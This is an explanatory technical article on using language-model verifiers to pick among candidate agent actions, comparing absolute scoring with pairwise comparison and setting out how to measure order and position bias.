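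They used four open-weight models as judges, two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For one experiment they wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program could check, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the rules. They then took answers that obeyed all three rules and made a second version of each that was more assertive, wordier or more flattering but still obeyed the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. When the judges scored the answers separately, they gave both versions the same score in 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

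A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones can easily give two equal answers the same score, so the study also used pairs in which one answer obeyed all the rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually identified the better answer. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply reduced the accuracy of comparison, especially when that answer had broken only one or two rules, but the accuracy of separate scores stayed about the same. This is the strongest part of the study, because a program had established which answer was better.

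The best-known figures come from another experiment, on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions with answers from six models. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred. They then told a language model to rewrite the losing answer in one of the three styles while keeping its facts and mistakes, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the judge's preference changed.

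| Change to the losing answer | Separate scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| Wordier and more complex | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

The paper calls these changes flips, although they result from rewriting an answer, not from reversing the order. Counterbalancing does not remove the problem, since the researchers had already combined the verdicts from both orders. It can offset the slot effect, which favors the other answer when the order is reversed, but a confident tone stays with the same answer in both orders. Larger judges were not clearly better. The average flip rate for comparison was 33% for the smaller Llama model and 38% for the larger one.

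The noise model can include this effect as an extra term. Suppose confident wording adds 0.1 to the worse action's rating when it is scored separately but 0.5 when the two actions are compared (both numbers are again invented). With the earlier values of d, s and t, separate scores pick the better action 61% of the time, while comparison picks it only 50% of the time, even with no slot effect. Once the wording outweighs the real difference, reducing the noise lowers accuracy because the verifier picks the wrong action more consistently.

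The MT-Bench result is weaker evidence than the test with formatting rules because MT-Bench has no correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the changed preferences were wrong. In an open-ended chat, some readers might reasonably prefer the more assertive version. The researchers also left out GPT models, partly because they could not obtain the token probabilities that their method uses, so the figures may not apply to stronger judges.

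An earlier study, *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the problem shrinks as judges improve. It tested models of that period on ordinary answer pairs from MT-Bench and on misleading pairs from the LLMBar dataset, in which one answer looks good but does not follow the instruction. The table shows the share of verdicts that matched human judgments.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Misleading pairs, scored separately | Misleading pairs, compared |
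|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 61% | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 67% | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 55% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 69% | 88% | 86% |

For all four models, comparison was better than separate scoring on ordinary pairs and worse on misleading ones. The loss on misleading pairs was 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 2 points for GPT-4o. The more often an agent's bad proposals look better than its good ones, the more the results on misleading pairs matter.

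Tool calls may offer fewer distractions than chat answers, though neither study of distracting features tested tool calls. A payment call, for example, has little room for a confident tone. A long shell script with comments has more room, as does any explanation the actor attaches to its proposal. Kang and colleagues removed one source of persuasive wording by withholding the actor's reasoning from the verifier.

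### Analyzing each candidate before comparing them

Jeong and colleagues also examined at what step comparison goes wrong. They had a judge write out the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but picked that answer anyway, so the mistake was often in how it weighed the flaw.

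The proposed remedy, PREPAIR, has the model analyze each answer in a separate call, without seeing the other. A final call receives both answers and both analyses and chooses between the answers. On the misleading pairs, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 54% and GPT-4o mini's from 68% to 78%. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both analyses in a single prompt that contained both answers, it reached only 38%, so keeping the answers apart during the analysis seems to matter.

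The method takes three calls per pair instead of one, although a program can reuse a candidate's analysis when comparing it with several others. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by about 3 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini. A verifier that checks actions could use the separate calls to predict the effect of each command and the final call to compare the predictions.

### Getting finer distinctions from separate scores

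Another way to reduce ties is to still score each action separately, but average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every possible score token, and the program normally keeps only the most likely one. Suppose the verifier in the card example gives action X a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives action Y a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so the program chooses X.

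Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judge models on MT-Bench and RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. Using the average of the judge's output distribution instead of its most likely token improved accuracy in 92 of 120 cases, across both separate scores and comparisons. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers separately from 1 to 9, its most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and comparing the average scores gave the right answer in 72% of those ties. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs.

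Using the average score instead of the most likely token closed much of the gap between scoring and comparing. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, it raised the accuracy of separate scores from 84.0% to 88.0%, and of comparison from 89.7% to 90.5%. Both methods used two calls per pair, because the researchers ran each comparison in both orders. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, separate scores with the average reached 79.3%, while the best version of comparison reached 76.8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a judge needs to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers, and they recommend comparison for large judges and separate scores for small ones.

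This approach requires access to token probabilities, and it works less well if the model reasons before it scores. After written reasoning, the probability is usually concentrated on one score, so the distribution adds little information. Llama-3.1-8B's result fell from 79.3% to 72.7% when it had to write an explanation before scoring. This is a problem for checking actions, because the verifier may need to reason about what a command will do.

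A program can instead run the whole call several times and average the scores, as Singhi and colleagues do with their yes-or-no verdicts. In the noise model, averaging five scores per action raises accuracy from 64% to 79%, which is higher than the accuracy of a single comparison with no slot effect. But scoring two actions this way takes ten calls instead of the one needed for a comparison, and like majority voting, it doesn't correct a mistake that the verifier makes every time.

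## What tests on agents show about scoring and comparing

In tests on agents and code, pairwise verifiers have usually chosen better than absolute ones, by about 1 to 12 percentage points. But the pairwise verifiers often used more computation, and the program used a different rule to turn their verdicts into a choice. Either difference could explain part of the advantage.

### Choosing among eight terminal commands

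Kang and colleagues ran the most direct test on single actions. Their actor was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained to work in a command-line terminal. At each step it generated eight candidate actions, and a verifier picked one for the harness to execute. In the main conditions, TMAX-9B was also the verifier. The tasks were 98 terminal jobs from TerminalBench-Lite, which covers areas such as software engineering, data processing and security. The researchers ran each task three times, for 294 runs per condition.

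The table shows the average share of runs that succeeded, which the paper calls Pass@1, and the number of runs this represents.

| Method | Success rate | Successful runs out of 294 |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step, no verifier | 50.00% | 147 |
| Eight actions, harness runs the first valid one | 49.66% | 146 |
| Eight actions, listwise verifier | 51.02% | 150 |
| Eight actions, absolute verifier | 52.38% | 154 |
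| Eight actions, pairwise verifier | 54.76% | 161 |

Sampling more actions did not help without a verifier to choose among them. The pairwise verifier did best, but it beat the absolute verifier by only 7 runs and the listwise verifier by only 11.

Kang and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the 98 tasks 100,000 times, keeping the three runs of each task together. The pairwise verifier gained 4.76 points over no verifier, with a 95% interval from −0.68 to +10.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a large gain. The paper gives no interval for the pairwise verifier against the other two forms. The pairwise verifier's lead over the absolute verifier is only half as large as its lead over no verifier. If both leads vary about equally between tasks, an experiment would need roughly five times as many tasks to distinguish the smaller one from zero.

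The result is more consistent in direction than in size. With four candidates instead of eight, the pairwise verifier again produced the most successful runs (160, against 155 for the absolute verifier and 145 for the listwise one). In seven further combinations of model, benchmark and harness, adding a pairwise verifier raised the success rate or left it unchanged. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, it raised TMAX-9B's rate from 21.7% to 27.3%.

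Those seven tests didn't include an absolute verifier, so they support checking actions but don't show that comparing is better than scoring. The same is true of an experiment in which Kwok and colleagues chose each action with their own verifier, which scores two candidates in one prompt. Increasing the number of candidates per step from one to nine raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on τ-Bench and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench.

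At one step of a run with the larger TMAX-27B model, a comparison picked out a small difference between two of the candidate actions. The agent had to make a web application's tests pass without editing the test files, and one error code was blocking the tests. Both actions changed the same configuration file, but one listed the error code under an option named `exclude` and the other under `ignoreCodes`. The verifier scored them 3 and 9, the harness ran the second, and the tests passed. The agent failed this task in all three runs without a verifier and succeeded in all three with one.

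The verifier's explanation was partly wrong, because it called `exclude` invalid when it is a valid option that filters files. The example still fits the hypothesis that showing two actions together directs the model's attention to where they differ, but it can't confirm it, because no absolute verifier scored the same two actions.

### Choosing among finished patches and solutions

Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found larger advantages when a model judged its own finished solutions. In the absolute version, the model scored each solution from 1 to 10 in a separate call, and the program took the one with the highest score. In the pairwise version, the model saw two solutions together and scored both on the same scale. The program gave each comparison a weight

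w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, τ)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and τ is a small minimum. A win by 9 to 2 therefore has a weight of 7/9, and a win by 6 to 5 has a weight of 1/9. Each solution's final score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Kang and colleagues combine comparisons by the same rule, with τ = 0.1.

To save calls, the program compares only some pairs. It first gives each solution a minimum number of comparisons. It then uses the remaining calls to compare solutions with similar standings, much as a Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players.

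GPT-OSS-20B generated 16 solutions to each problem from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Its success rate was 66.1% when it scored the solutions separately and 73.3% when it compared them. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the rates were 39.4% and 46.1%. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, comparing did better than scoring by 10.0 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and 6.7 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

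Singh and colleagues also tested patches written by an agent. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eight patches for each of the 300 reported software issues in SWE-bench Lite. The same model then chose a patch after reading only the issue and the proposed code changes. It had no access to the rest of the code or to test results, much like a verifier judging an action before it runs. Taking the first patch resolved 26.3% of issues, scoring patches separately resolved 28.3%, and comparing them resolved 33.3%, which was 15 more issues than scoring.

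Kwok and colleagues compared the same two approaches on SWE-bench Lite and found a much smaller difference: 29.7% for separate scoring and 31.0% for the *V1* method, or about 4 issues in 300. The candidate patches were evidently not the same, because the success rate without a verifier was 23.5% in this experiment. The measured advantage of comparison has therefore ranged from 1.3 to 5 points on this benchmark alone.

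### How much more computation the comparisons used

Kang and colleagues' pairwise verifier made 22 to 25 calls per step, compared with eight for the absolute verifier and one for the listwise verifier. The pairwise verifier used a tournament to avoid comparing all 28 possible pairs. Over a whole run, the listwise verifier wrote about 600 tokens, the absolute verifier 7,000 and the pairwise verifier 125,700.

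The pairwise verifier generated 18 times as much text as the absolute one and gained 7 successful runs out of 294. It made only about three times as many calls, so its output per call was roughly six times as long. This is because the absolute prompt limits the model to 30 words of reasoning and 40 words of prediction, while the pairwise prompt asks for 45 to 160 tokens of reasoning about both actions. An advantage for the pairwise verifier could therefore come from seeing both actions or from reasoning at greater length.

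The extra text also takes time. Even if all the calls that can run in parallel do so, a run has to wait for an estimated 26,600 more tokens with comparison, and at most 1,300 more with either of the other two forms.

Kang and colleagues gave the pairwise verifier still more computation, but this did not reliably improve its choices. Generating five responses per pair with a version trained for the job used five times as much output, yet success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%. A variant they call rubric scaling more than doubled the output and gained one successful run. Letting the model think at length before each answer raised the success rate but used nearly five times as much output.

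In a more informative test, the researchers told the pairwise verifier to reply with only the letter A or B, and used the model's probability for each letter as the strength of its preference. Success rose to 56.1% (165 runs), compared with 154 runs for the absolute verifier. The pairwise verifier gives 22 to 25 one-token replies per step, or about 500 tokens in a typical 21-step run, so longer explanations can't account for its lead.

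This result did not hold in other settings. With four candidates, the one-letter verifier and the absolute verifier each had 155 successful runs. With the smaller TMAX-4B model, the one-letter verifier succeeded in 38.1% of runs, slightly below the 38.8% without any verifier. The test also changed both the length of the reply and the precision of the score, since a probability can express finer differences than a whole-number score.

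Short output doesn't make comparison cheap, because every call has to include the task and the history. Making 25 comparisons means processing the history 25 times. Cutting the replies to one letter reduced the estimated cost of a run, including the actor, only from 17.4 cents to 13.8 cents.

All of these tests varied how much computation the pairwise verifier used. None gave the absolute verifier a similar number of calls, for example by scoring each of the eight actions three times and averaging. Under the noise model, this could matter. With the invented values used earlier, averaging three scores per action raises the chance of picking the better of two actions from 64% to 73%, the same as for a single comparison with no slot effect.

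In one experiment, Singh and colleagues gave scoring and comparison 64 calls each for writing and judging solutions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved about 33% of programming problems when it scored its solutions and 45% when it compared them. This is the strongest evidence that comparison's advantage does not come only from using more calls. But the two methods divided their calls differently. Scoring used 32 calls to write solutions and 32 to score them once each, while comparison used 16 to write solutions and 48 to compare them.

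The scoring method therefore had more candidates to choose from. A larger set is more likely to contain a correct solution but, as Rho and Lee found, it is also more likely to contain a wrong one that scores too high. Scoring the same 16 solutions three times each would have been a closer match. Calls are also an imperfect measure of computation, because a prompt with two solutions is longer than a prompt with one.

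Unequal budgets also affect Kwok and colleagues' comparison with other methods. N is the number of candidates, and the results are percentages of problems solved. AIME, like HMMT, is a mathematics competition.

| Method | Verification budget | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | none | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Absolute verifier | N | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| Pairwise method from *V1* | 3N | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
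| Kwok and colleagues' method | 2N | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

The absolute verifier had the smallest budget and the lowest scores of the three verifiers. Budget can't explain all the differences in the table, because Kwok and colleagues' method matched or beat the *V1* method with fewer calls. But the table doesn't show how the absolute verifier would have done with two or three scores per candidate.

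Another of their experiments suggests that extra comparisons soon add little. With 20 finished runs for each Terminal-Bench task, the *V1* method picked a successful run for 64.6% of tasks after 1,400 comparisons and for 65.5% after 9,800. If repeated scoring levels off in the same way, more calls might not close the absolute verifier's gap, but that needs a separate test.

### How much of the advantage comes from rounding

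Kwok and colleagues' main result is easy to mistake for evidence about comparison. Their verifier scores two finished runs in one prompt, and the program averages the possible scores by probability, as Wang and colleagues do. The prompt uses letters for the scores, so that each one is a single token. The score of a run τ at task x is

R(x, τ) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g) φ(v_g)

Here v_g is one of G score tokens, p(v_g) is the probability that the model assigns to it, and φ(v_g) is its numerical value. The inner sum is the expected score. The program averages this over C criteria, such as whether the output has the right format, and over K repetitions. After rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1, it turns them into the probability that run i is better than run j:

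P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)))

The two runs tied in 27% of comparisons when the program kept only the most likely whole-number score, but never tied when it used expected scores. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, accuracy on pairs of successful and failed terminal runs rose from 73.1% to 77.5% as the number of score tokens in the calculation rose from 1 to 20.

Both of those accuracies come from a prompt that contains both runs, so the difference between them shows the value of not rounding the scores, not the value of seeing the runs together. Kwok and colleagues likewise write that finer scores give the verifier no new information about a run.

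Their measure of how well the scores separate good runs from bad supports this reading. This measure, the average gap between successful and failed runs divided by the standard deviation of that gap, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps were normally distributed, this would raise accuracy by less than one point. Most of the 4.4-point gain therefore probably came from pairs that had been tied, which counted as incorrect because the successful run must have the higher score.

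In one pair examined in detail, the agents had to rewrite a slow database query to run faster with the same output. One agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly. The other gave up waiting and tested against a modified copy of the database, and its query failed the benchmark's hidden test. The verifier judged this pair 100 times.

| How the program read the scores | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
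|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5-point scale | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5-point scale | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20-point scale | 77 | 0 | 23 |

Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given the right answer about 56 times out of 100, so the expected scores did add useful information. But they ranked the failed run higher 31 and 23 times, while the whole-number scores never did. Which version is better depends on how the harness handles ties. If it must choose one of two proposals, the expected score is better. If it keeps the actor's proposal unless an alternative clearly wins, rounding would have prevented every bad replacement on this pair.

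Averaging 16 whole-number judgments also reduced the tie rate, to 5.5%, but the average was only about as accurate as a single expected score. Repeating the expected score 16 times raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Splitting the judgment into three criteria gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one criterion alone.

Developers can't get token probabilities from some models. For these models, Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both runs and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the scores. A single judgment made this way was right for 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores, which tied on 10.9% of pairs.

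An absolute verifier can also use expected scores. Wang and colleagues found that using them helped more when GPT-4o scored candidates separately than when it compared them. The absolute verifiers in all three agent studies returned whole numbers, which put them at a disadvantage unrelated to seeing one candidate at a time.

Two programming problems in *V1* illustrate where finer scores might help and where they probably would not. In the first, the absolute verifier gave 12 of 16 solutions the maximum score of 10, and the solution selected was too slow. Comparison selected a faster one that passed. Expected scores might have separated the 12 tied solutions. In the second, only one of the 16 solutions was correct. The absolute verifier gave it 8 and gave a wrong solution 10, but the correct solution won its comparisons. Finer scores are unlikely to reverse a two-point error, so the comparison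 itself seems to have identified the correct solution.

### A stronger verifier helped more than a different form

In Kang and colleagues' experiment, replacing the verifier model had a much larger effect than changing the form of the check. With the same actor, the agent succeeded in 200 of 294 runs (68.0%) when GPT-5.6 Sol was the listwise verifier and in 150 when TMAX-9B was. Switching TMAX-9B from listwise to pairwise checks added only 11 successes.

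The result also shows that the actor was already proposing useful actions that the weaker verifier failed to pick. A developer with a small verifier model may therefore gain more from calling a stronger model once per step than from running two dozen comparisons with the small one. Because of the cost, the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol only in listwise form, so it is unknown whether pairwise checks would have improved its choices.

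Training can transfer some of the stronger model's ability to a smaller one. Kang and colleagues trained a copy of TMAX-9B on about 117,000 comparisons by GPT-5.6 Sol, including its reasoning and scores. Using this copy as the pairwise verifier raised success from 54.8% to 57.1% (168 runs). The gain over no verifier was 7.1 points (interval 1.4 to 12.9), so it is more certain than the gain from the untrained pairwise verifier. On tasks outside the training set, the small verifier favored the same action as GPT-5.6 Sol at 58% of steps, up from 39% before training.

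GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, reviewed the remaining disagreements and picked out those in which the small verifier was clearly wrong. About two-thirds of these concerned what a command would do or whether it could run at all. In one, an agent needed to start a web server on port 9090. One candidate action first searched for running processes whose command line contained "9090" and killed them. Its own command line did too, so it could kill itself before starting the server. The trained verifier flagged the search as too broad but still favored this action, 7 to 5. GPT-5.6 Sol favored the alternative, 9 to 2.

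Comparing two commands doesn't help if the verifier can't work out what they do, and a weak verifier can lower the success rate. When the 4-billion-parameter TMAX model compared three finished runs of each task and picked one, success fell to 34.7%, from 38.8% for a single run.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the candidate actions in their study have no labels showing which were correct, so they can't measure how often each form of verifier chose the best action. The comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol measure agreement with a stronger model, which may be wrong. Task success is more meaningful but indirect, because it depends on about twenty choices in a row. A verifier could choose better at most steps and still fail the task because of one bad command.

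### What a fair test would hold fixed

A test of whether comparing is better than scoring should give both verifiers the same candidates. This is simple with stored runs or patches. It is harder with single actions, because each choice changes the candidates that follow. For these, a team can save states from earlier runs, with eight candidate actions for each state, and have both verifiers judge those actions.

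An experiment in *V1* shows how a comparison of judging methods can mislead when the candidates also change. Singh and colleagues trained two copies of a model to write code and judge it, one with absolute judgments and the other with pairwise ones. On CodeContests the pairwise copy finished 7.3 points ahead. But it had also learned to write better code and was already about 6 points ahead before either copy judged anything, so most of the final gap may have come from better solutions.

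The absolute and pairwise verifiers should also be the same model with the same information, and their instructions should differ only where scoring or comparing requires it. In Kang and colleagues' test, only the absolute prompt capped the scores of repeated or premature actions. Dai and Huang's *TwinCheck* includes an absolute verifier as a control for its pairwise check.

Tests that compare scoring with pairwise comparison should give both methods the same amount of computation, counting tokens read as well as tokens written. With eight candidate actions, 24 calls allow either three scores per action or 24 comparisons. If the verifier judges every pair in both orders, 24 calls cover only 12 pairs.

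The rule that turns judgments into a choice can matter as much as the judgments. On one set of programming problems, Singh and colleagues' method solved 76.3% when it focused its comparisons on closely matched solutions and 72.5% when it compared random pairs with the same budget. This 3.8-point difference is larger than the gap between the pairwise and absolute verifiers in Kang and colleagues' test.

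A program can apply the same rule whether the two actions are scored in a shared prompt or in separate prompts. For each pair in the tournament, it would compute the winner and the margin from the two actions' expected scores. If the candidates, the model and the budget are also the same, any remaining difference in accuracy comes from showing the two actions together.

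## Measuring how much the order of presentation matters

A pairwise verifier's result can depend on which candidate comes first, even when the candidates and budget are fixed. A developer can measure this by having the verifier judge every pair in both orders and counting how often each of the four possible outcomes occurs. Those counts show how often the verdict changes with the order, which position the verifier favors and how misleading a test in only one order would be.

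### Four outcomes for each pair

The test has four steps:

1. Collect a fixed set of pairs, preferably from points in real tasks where the harness would call the verifier. An outcome check or a human label should show which action in each pair is better.
2. Have the verifier judge every pair in both orders. Keep the history, the instructions, the wording of the actions, the model version and the sampling settings identical.
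3. Run some of the prompts again without any change, to measure repeat stability. Turn off any cache that returns stored replies, because it would make the verifier look perfectly stable.
4. Translate each reply from a letter into an action, and sort the pairs by outcome.

The table shows the outcomes for 100 invented pairs.

| Outcome | Reply when the better action is A | Reply when the better action is B | Pairs |
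|---|---|---|---|
| a: better action both times | A | B | 60 |
| b: worse action both times | B | A | 10 |
| c: first slot both times | A | A | 25 |
| d: second slot both times | B | B | 5 |

With N pairs in total, the main measures are:

- **Order consistency:** (a + b) / N = 70%
- **Flips:** (c + d) / N = 30%
- **Accuracy with the better action first:** (a + c) / N = 85%
- **Accuracy with the better action second:** (a + d) / N = 65%
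- **Order-averaged accuracy:** the mean of those two, 75%
- **First-slot share:** the share of all 200 verdicts that went to the first slot, (a + b + 2c) / 2N = 60%

Only the accuracy figures require knowing which action is better. Without that knowledge, a developer can't tell a from b but can still count c and d, because those pairs get the same letter in both orders. Order effects are therefore much easier to measure than accuracy.

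### How a test in one order inflates accuracy

If the developer had tested every pair only with the better action first, the reported accuracy would be 85%, with no sign that it drops to 65% in the other order. Judging each pair once in a random order would give about 75% and an estimate of how often the judge picks the first action shown, but it can't count the pairs where the verdict changes when the order is swapped.

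Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrue*, describe entering a competition in which models check scientific claims against tables and figures. Most claims came with both the original evidence, which supported them, and an altered copy, which didn't. The practice data always listed the supporting version first.

The researchers combined the scores that several models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave each version. When the combined scores for the two versions were close, they showed both to Opus and asked which one supported the claim. This appeared to raise accuracy on the practice pairs to 96.9%. They then tried the reversed order and found that Opus was right 97% of the time when the supporting evidence came first and 82% when it came second.

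The two figures average 89.5%. If both cover the same pairs and every reply named one of the images, they also limit the number of flips. Opus was wrong on 3% of pairs in the file's order, so at most 3% of pairs went from wrong to right when the order was reversed. The share that went from right to wrong is 15 points larger, so between 15% and 21% of the pairs flipped.

The software around the model can also introduce an order effect. Another of the team's methods scored each version separately and labeled the higher-scoring one as supporting the claim. Its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 94.9% when ties went to the row listed first, although no model had compared the two versions. Bao and colleagues submitted the system without this advantage as their main entry and the one that used Opus's comparisons as a separate, labeled run.

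### Which slot the flips favor

In a pair where the verifier picks the same action both times, one verdict goes to the first slot and one to the second. A pair of type c adds two first-slot verdicts and a pair of type d adds none. The first-slot share is therefore

(a + b + 2c) / 2N = 1/2 + (c − d) / 2N

The difference in accuracy between the two orders is (c − d) / N, which is twice the distance of the first-slot share from 50%. The 20-point difference in the invented test corresponds to a share of 60%, and the 15-point difference for Opus to 57.5%.

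When there are no ties, the first-slot share and the flip rate together determine c and d. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) used GPT-4o to compare pairs of explanations for credit-card recommendations. One explanation in each pair contained only claims that had passed an automatic check against the data behind the recommendation. The other was unchecked, and its writer had seen only a summary. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4o judged in both orders which explanation was more useful, and it never declared a tie. It chose the first slot in 83% of its 300 verdicts, and 66% of the pairs flipped.

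A flip rate of 66% means c + d = 99 pairs. A first-slot share of 83% means c − d is also 99, so all the flips were toward the first slot. Gupta correctly notes that neither percentage can be calculated from the other, since the flip rate would be the same if the flips were split evenly between the slots.

In a test like this, the order can determine the winner. Gupta reports average preference scores for the checked explanations, with each flip counted as half a win. These scores imply that GPT-4o chose the unchecked explanation in both orders for 44 pairs and the checked one for 7. The unchecked explanation would therefore have won 143 of 150 comparisons (95%) if it had always come first, but only 29% if it had always come second. Gupta writes that a test in one order would show it winning 83 to 17, but 83% is the share of verdicts across both orders that favored whichever explanation came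 first, not either explanation's win rate.

Order can affect many choices even when the first-slot share is 50%. If c and d are both 20 in a test of 100 pairs, the share is 50% and accuracy is the same in both orders, yet 40 pairs flip. For each of those pairs, the layout of the prompt or chance determines which action the harness runs. A developer should therefore report the flip rate along with the share.

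### Separating position bias from noise

A verifier that picks at random also flips on half the pairs on average, because each of the four outcomes is equally likely, and its first-slot share is 50%. More generally, suppose a verifier picks action X with probability p regardless of the order. The chance that it picks the first slot both times is p(1 − p), and so is the chance that it picks the second slot both times. On average, noise alone therefore adds equally to c and d and flips at most half the pairs. GPT-4o's flip rate of 66% in Gupta's test is higher than random replies would produce.

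There are two ways to check for position bias. The first is to compare the flip rate with how often the verdict changes when the identical prompt is run again. Without an order effect, the two rates should be about the same. If repeated prompts gave a different verdict 10% of the time in the invented test, noise would explain about 10 of the 30 flips. The developer should repeat prompts in both orders, because a verifier can be stable in one order and unstable in the other.

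Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for twelve commercial models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families in *Judging the Judges*. The models judged answers from MT-Bench and software-development work from another benchmark, DevBench. The researchers ran a sample of prompts three times each and measured how often a model gave its most common verdict. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 0.90 on DevBench.

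This measure makes a verifier look more stable than comparing two runs would. If the three verdicts are A, A and B, the score is 2/3, but only one of the three possible pairs of runs agrees. With three runs, the chance that two randomly chosen runs disagree is at most twice the difference between the score and 1, which comes to at most 6% for GPT-4 and 20% for Claude 3 Haiku. When Shi and colleagues reversed the order, the verdict was inconsistent for 18% of the compared pairs with GPT-4 and 77% with Claude 3 Haiku, so noise can't account for most of the inconsistency.

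The second check is a sign test of c against d. If the verifier has no preferred slot, each flip is equally likely to be of either type. A split at least as uneven as 25 to 5 would then happen in about one in 3,000 tests, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 13 in more than half of them. With five flips or fewer, the test can't reach the usual 5% threshold even if all the flips go to the same slot.

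The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. With 100 pairs, an approximate 95% interval for the 20-point difference in accuracy runs from 10 to 30 points. Both the test and the interval assume that the pairs are independent. Many pairs from one agent run share most of their history, so they provide less evidence than the same number of pairs from different tasks.

Some verifiers give the same reply whenever a prompt is repeated, but change their verdict on close pairs when the order is swapped, favoring the first slot about as often as the second. Their verdicts on these pairs depend on the exact text of the prompt. This differs from the usual position bias, which favors one slot overall. It also isn't random noise, so averaging repeated runs of the same prompt can't remove it.

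### Ties and unusable replies

If the verifier can answer TIE, a pair can have a winner in one order and a tie in the other. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, call a verdict consistent only if the same candidate wins both times or both verdicts are ties. Shi and colleagues also treat a tie in only one order as inconsistent, and count the pair toward the slot that won in the other order. Under either rule, a verifier can have many inconsistent pairs without ever switching its preference from one candidate to the other.

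If the verifier picks an alternative in one order and returns a tie in the other, the harness has weak support for replacing the actor's action. If the verifier picks a different action in each order, the support is conflicting. This difference can affect what the harness does, so a developer can reserve "flip" for a change from one action to the other and count half-ties separately.

The first-slot share can include ties as half a choice for each slot. If h₁ pairs have a tie in one order and a first-slot win in the other, and h₂ have a tie and a second-slot win, then

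first-slot share = 1/2 + (c − d) / 2N + (h₁ − h₂) / 4N

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries from SummEval, a set of texts with human ratings, and allowed ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs when the order was swapped. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. In the other 113, it declared a tie in one order but not the other. These ties hardly affect the conclusion that Haiku favors the second position, but such ties made up a quarter of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 142 inconsistent pairs.

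Unusable replies should also be counted separately. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an order consistency of 92% on DevBench, the highest of the models that Shi and colleagues tested. But 96% of its replies were missing or unparseable, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from that figure.

### Is it the slot or the label?

Most prompts label the first action A and the second B, so a verifier that favors the first action may be favoring its position or its label. The tests by Shi and colleagues, Ai and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues keep each label in the same position, so none of them can separate the two explanations.

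Replacing the labels A and B with 1 and 2 is an easy first check. If the first-slot share changes, the labels matter. If it stays the same, they may still matter, because a model that favors "A" might favor "1" for the same reason. A better test also prints the action labeled B before the one labeled A, so that each pair appears in four layouts, with either action first and either label on the first action.

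Suppose the verifier picks the first slot 60% of the time when that slot is labeled A and 52% when it is labeled B. The average is 56%, 6 points above an even split, so the verifier has a 6-point preference for the first slot. Each result differs from that average by 4 points depending on the label, so the verifier also has a 4-point preference for the letter A.

Testing a fixed prompt with the actions in both orders is enough to measure the combined effect of position and label, and reversing the actions balances the two together. Separating them is useful when a developer wants to change the prompt, for example by using file names as labels or by asking for a score for each action instead of a letter.

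### Measuring order effects on a continuous scale

The counts depend on the mixture of easy and difficult pairs. A statistical model can estimate the order effect more directly. Adding an order term δ to the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(first wins) = exp(R₁ + δ) / (exp(R₁ + δ) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the qualities of the candidates in the first and second slots. A positive δ favors the first slot. The log-odds of a first-slot win are R₁ − R₂ + δ. Reversing the pair changes the sign of the quality difference but leaves δ as it was, which is why two orders can separate them.

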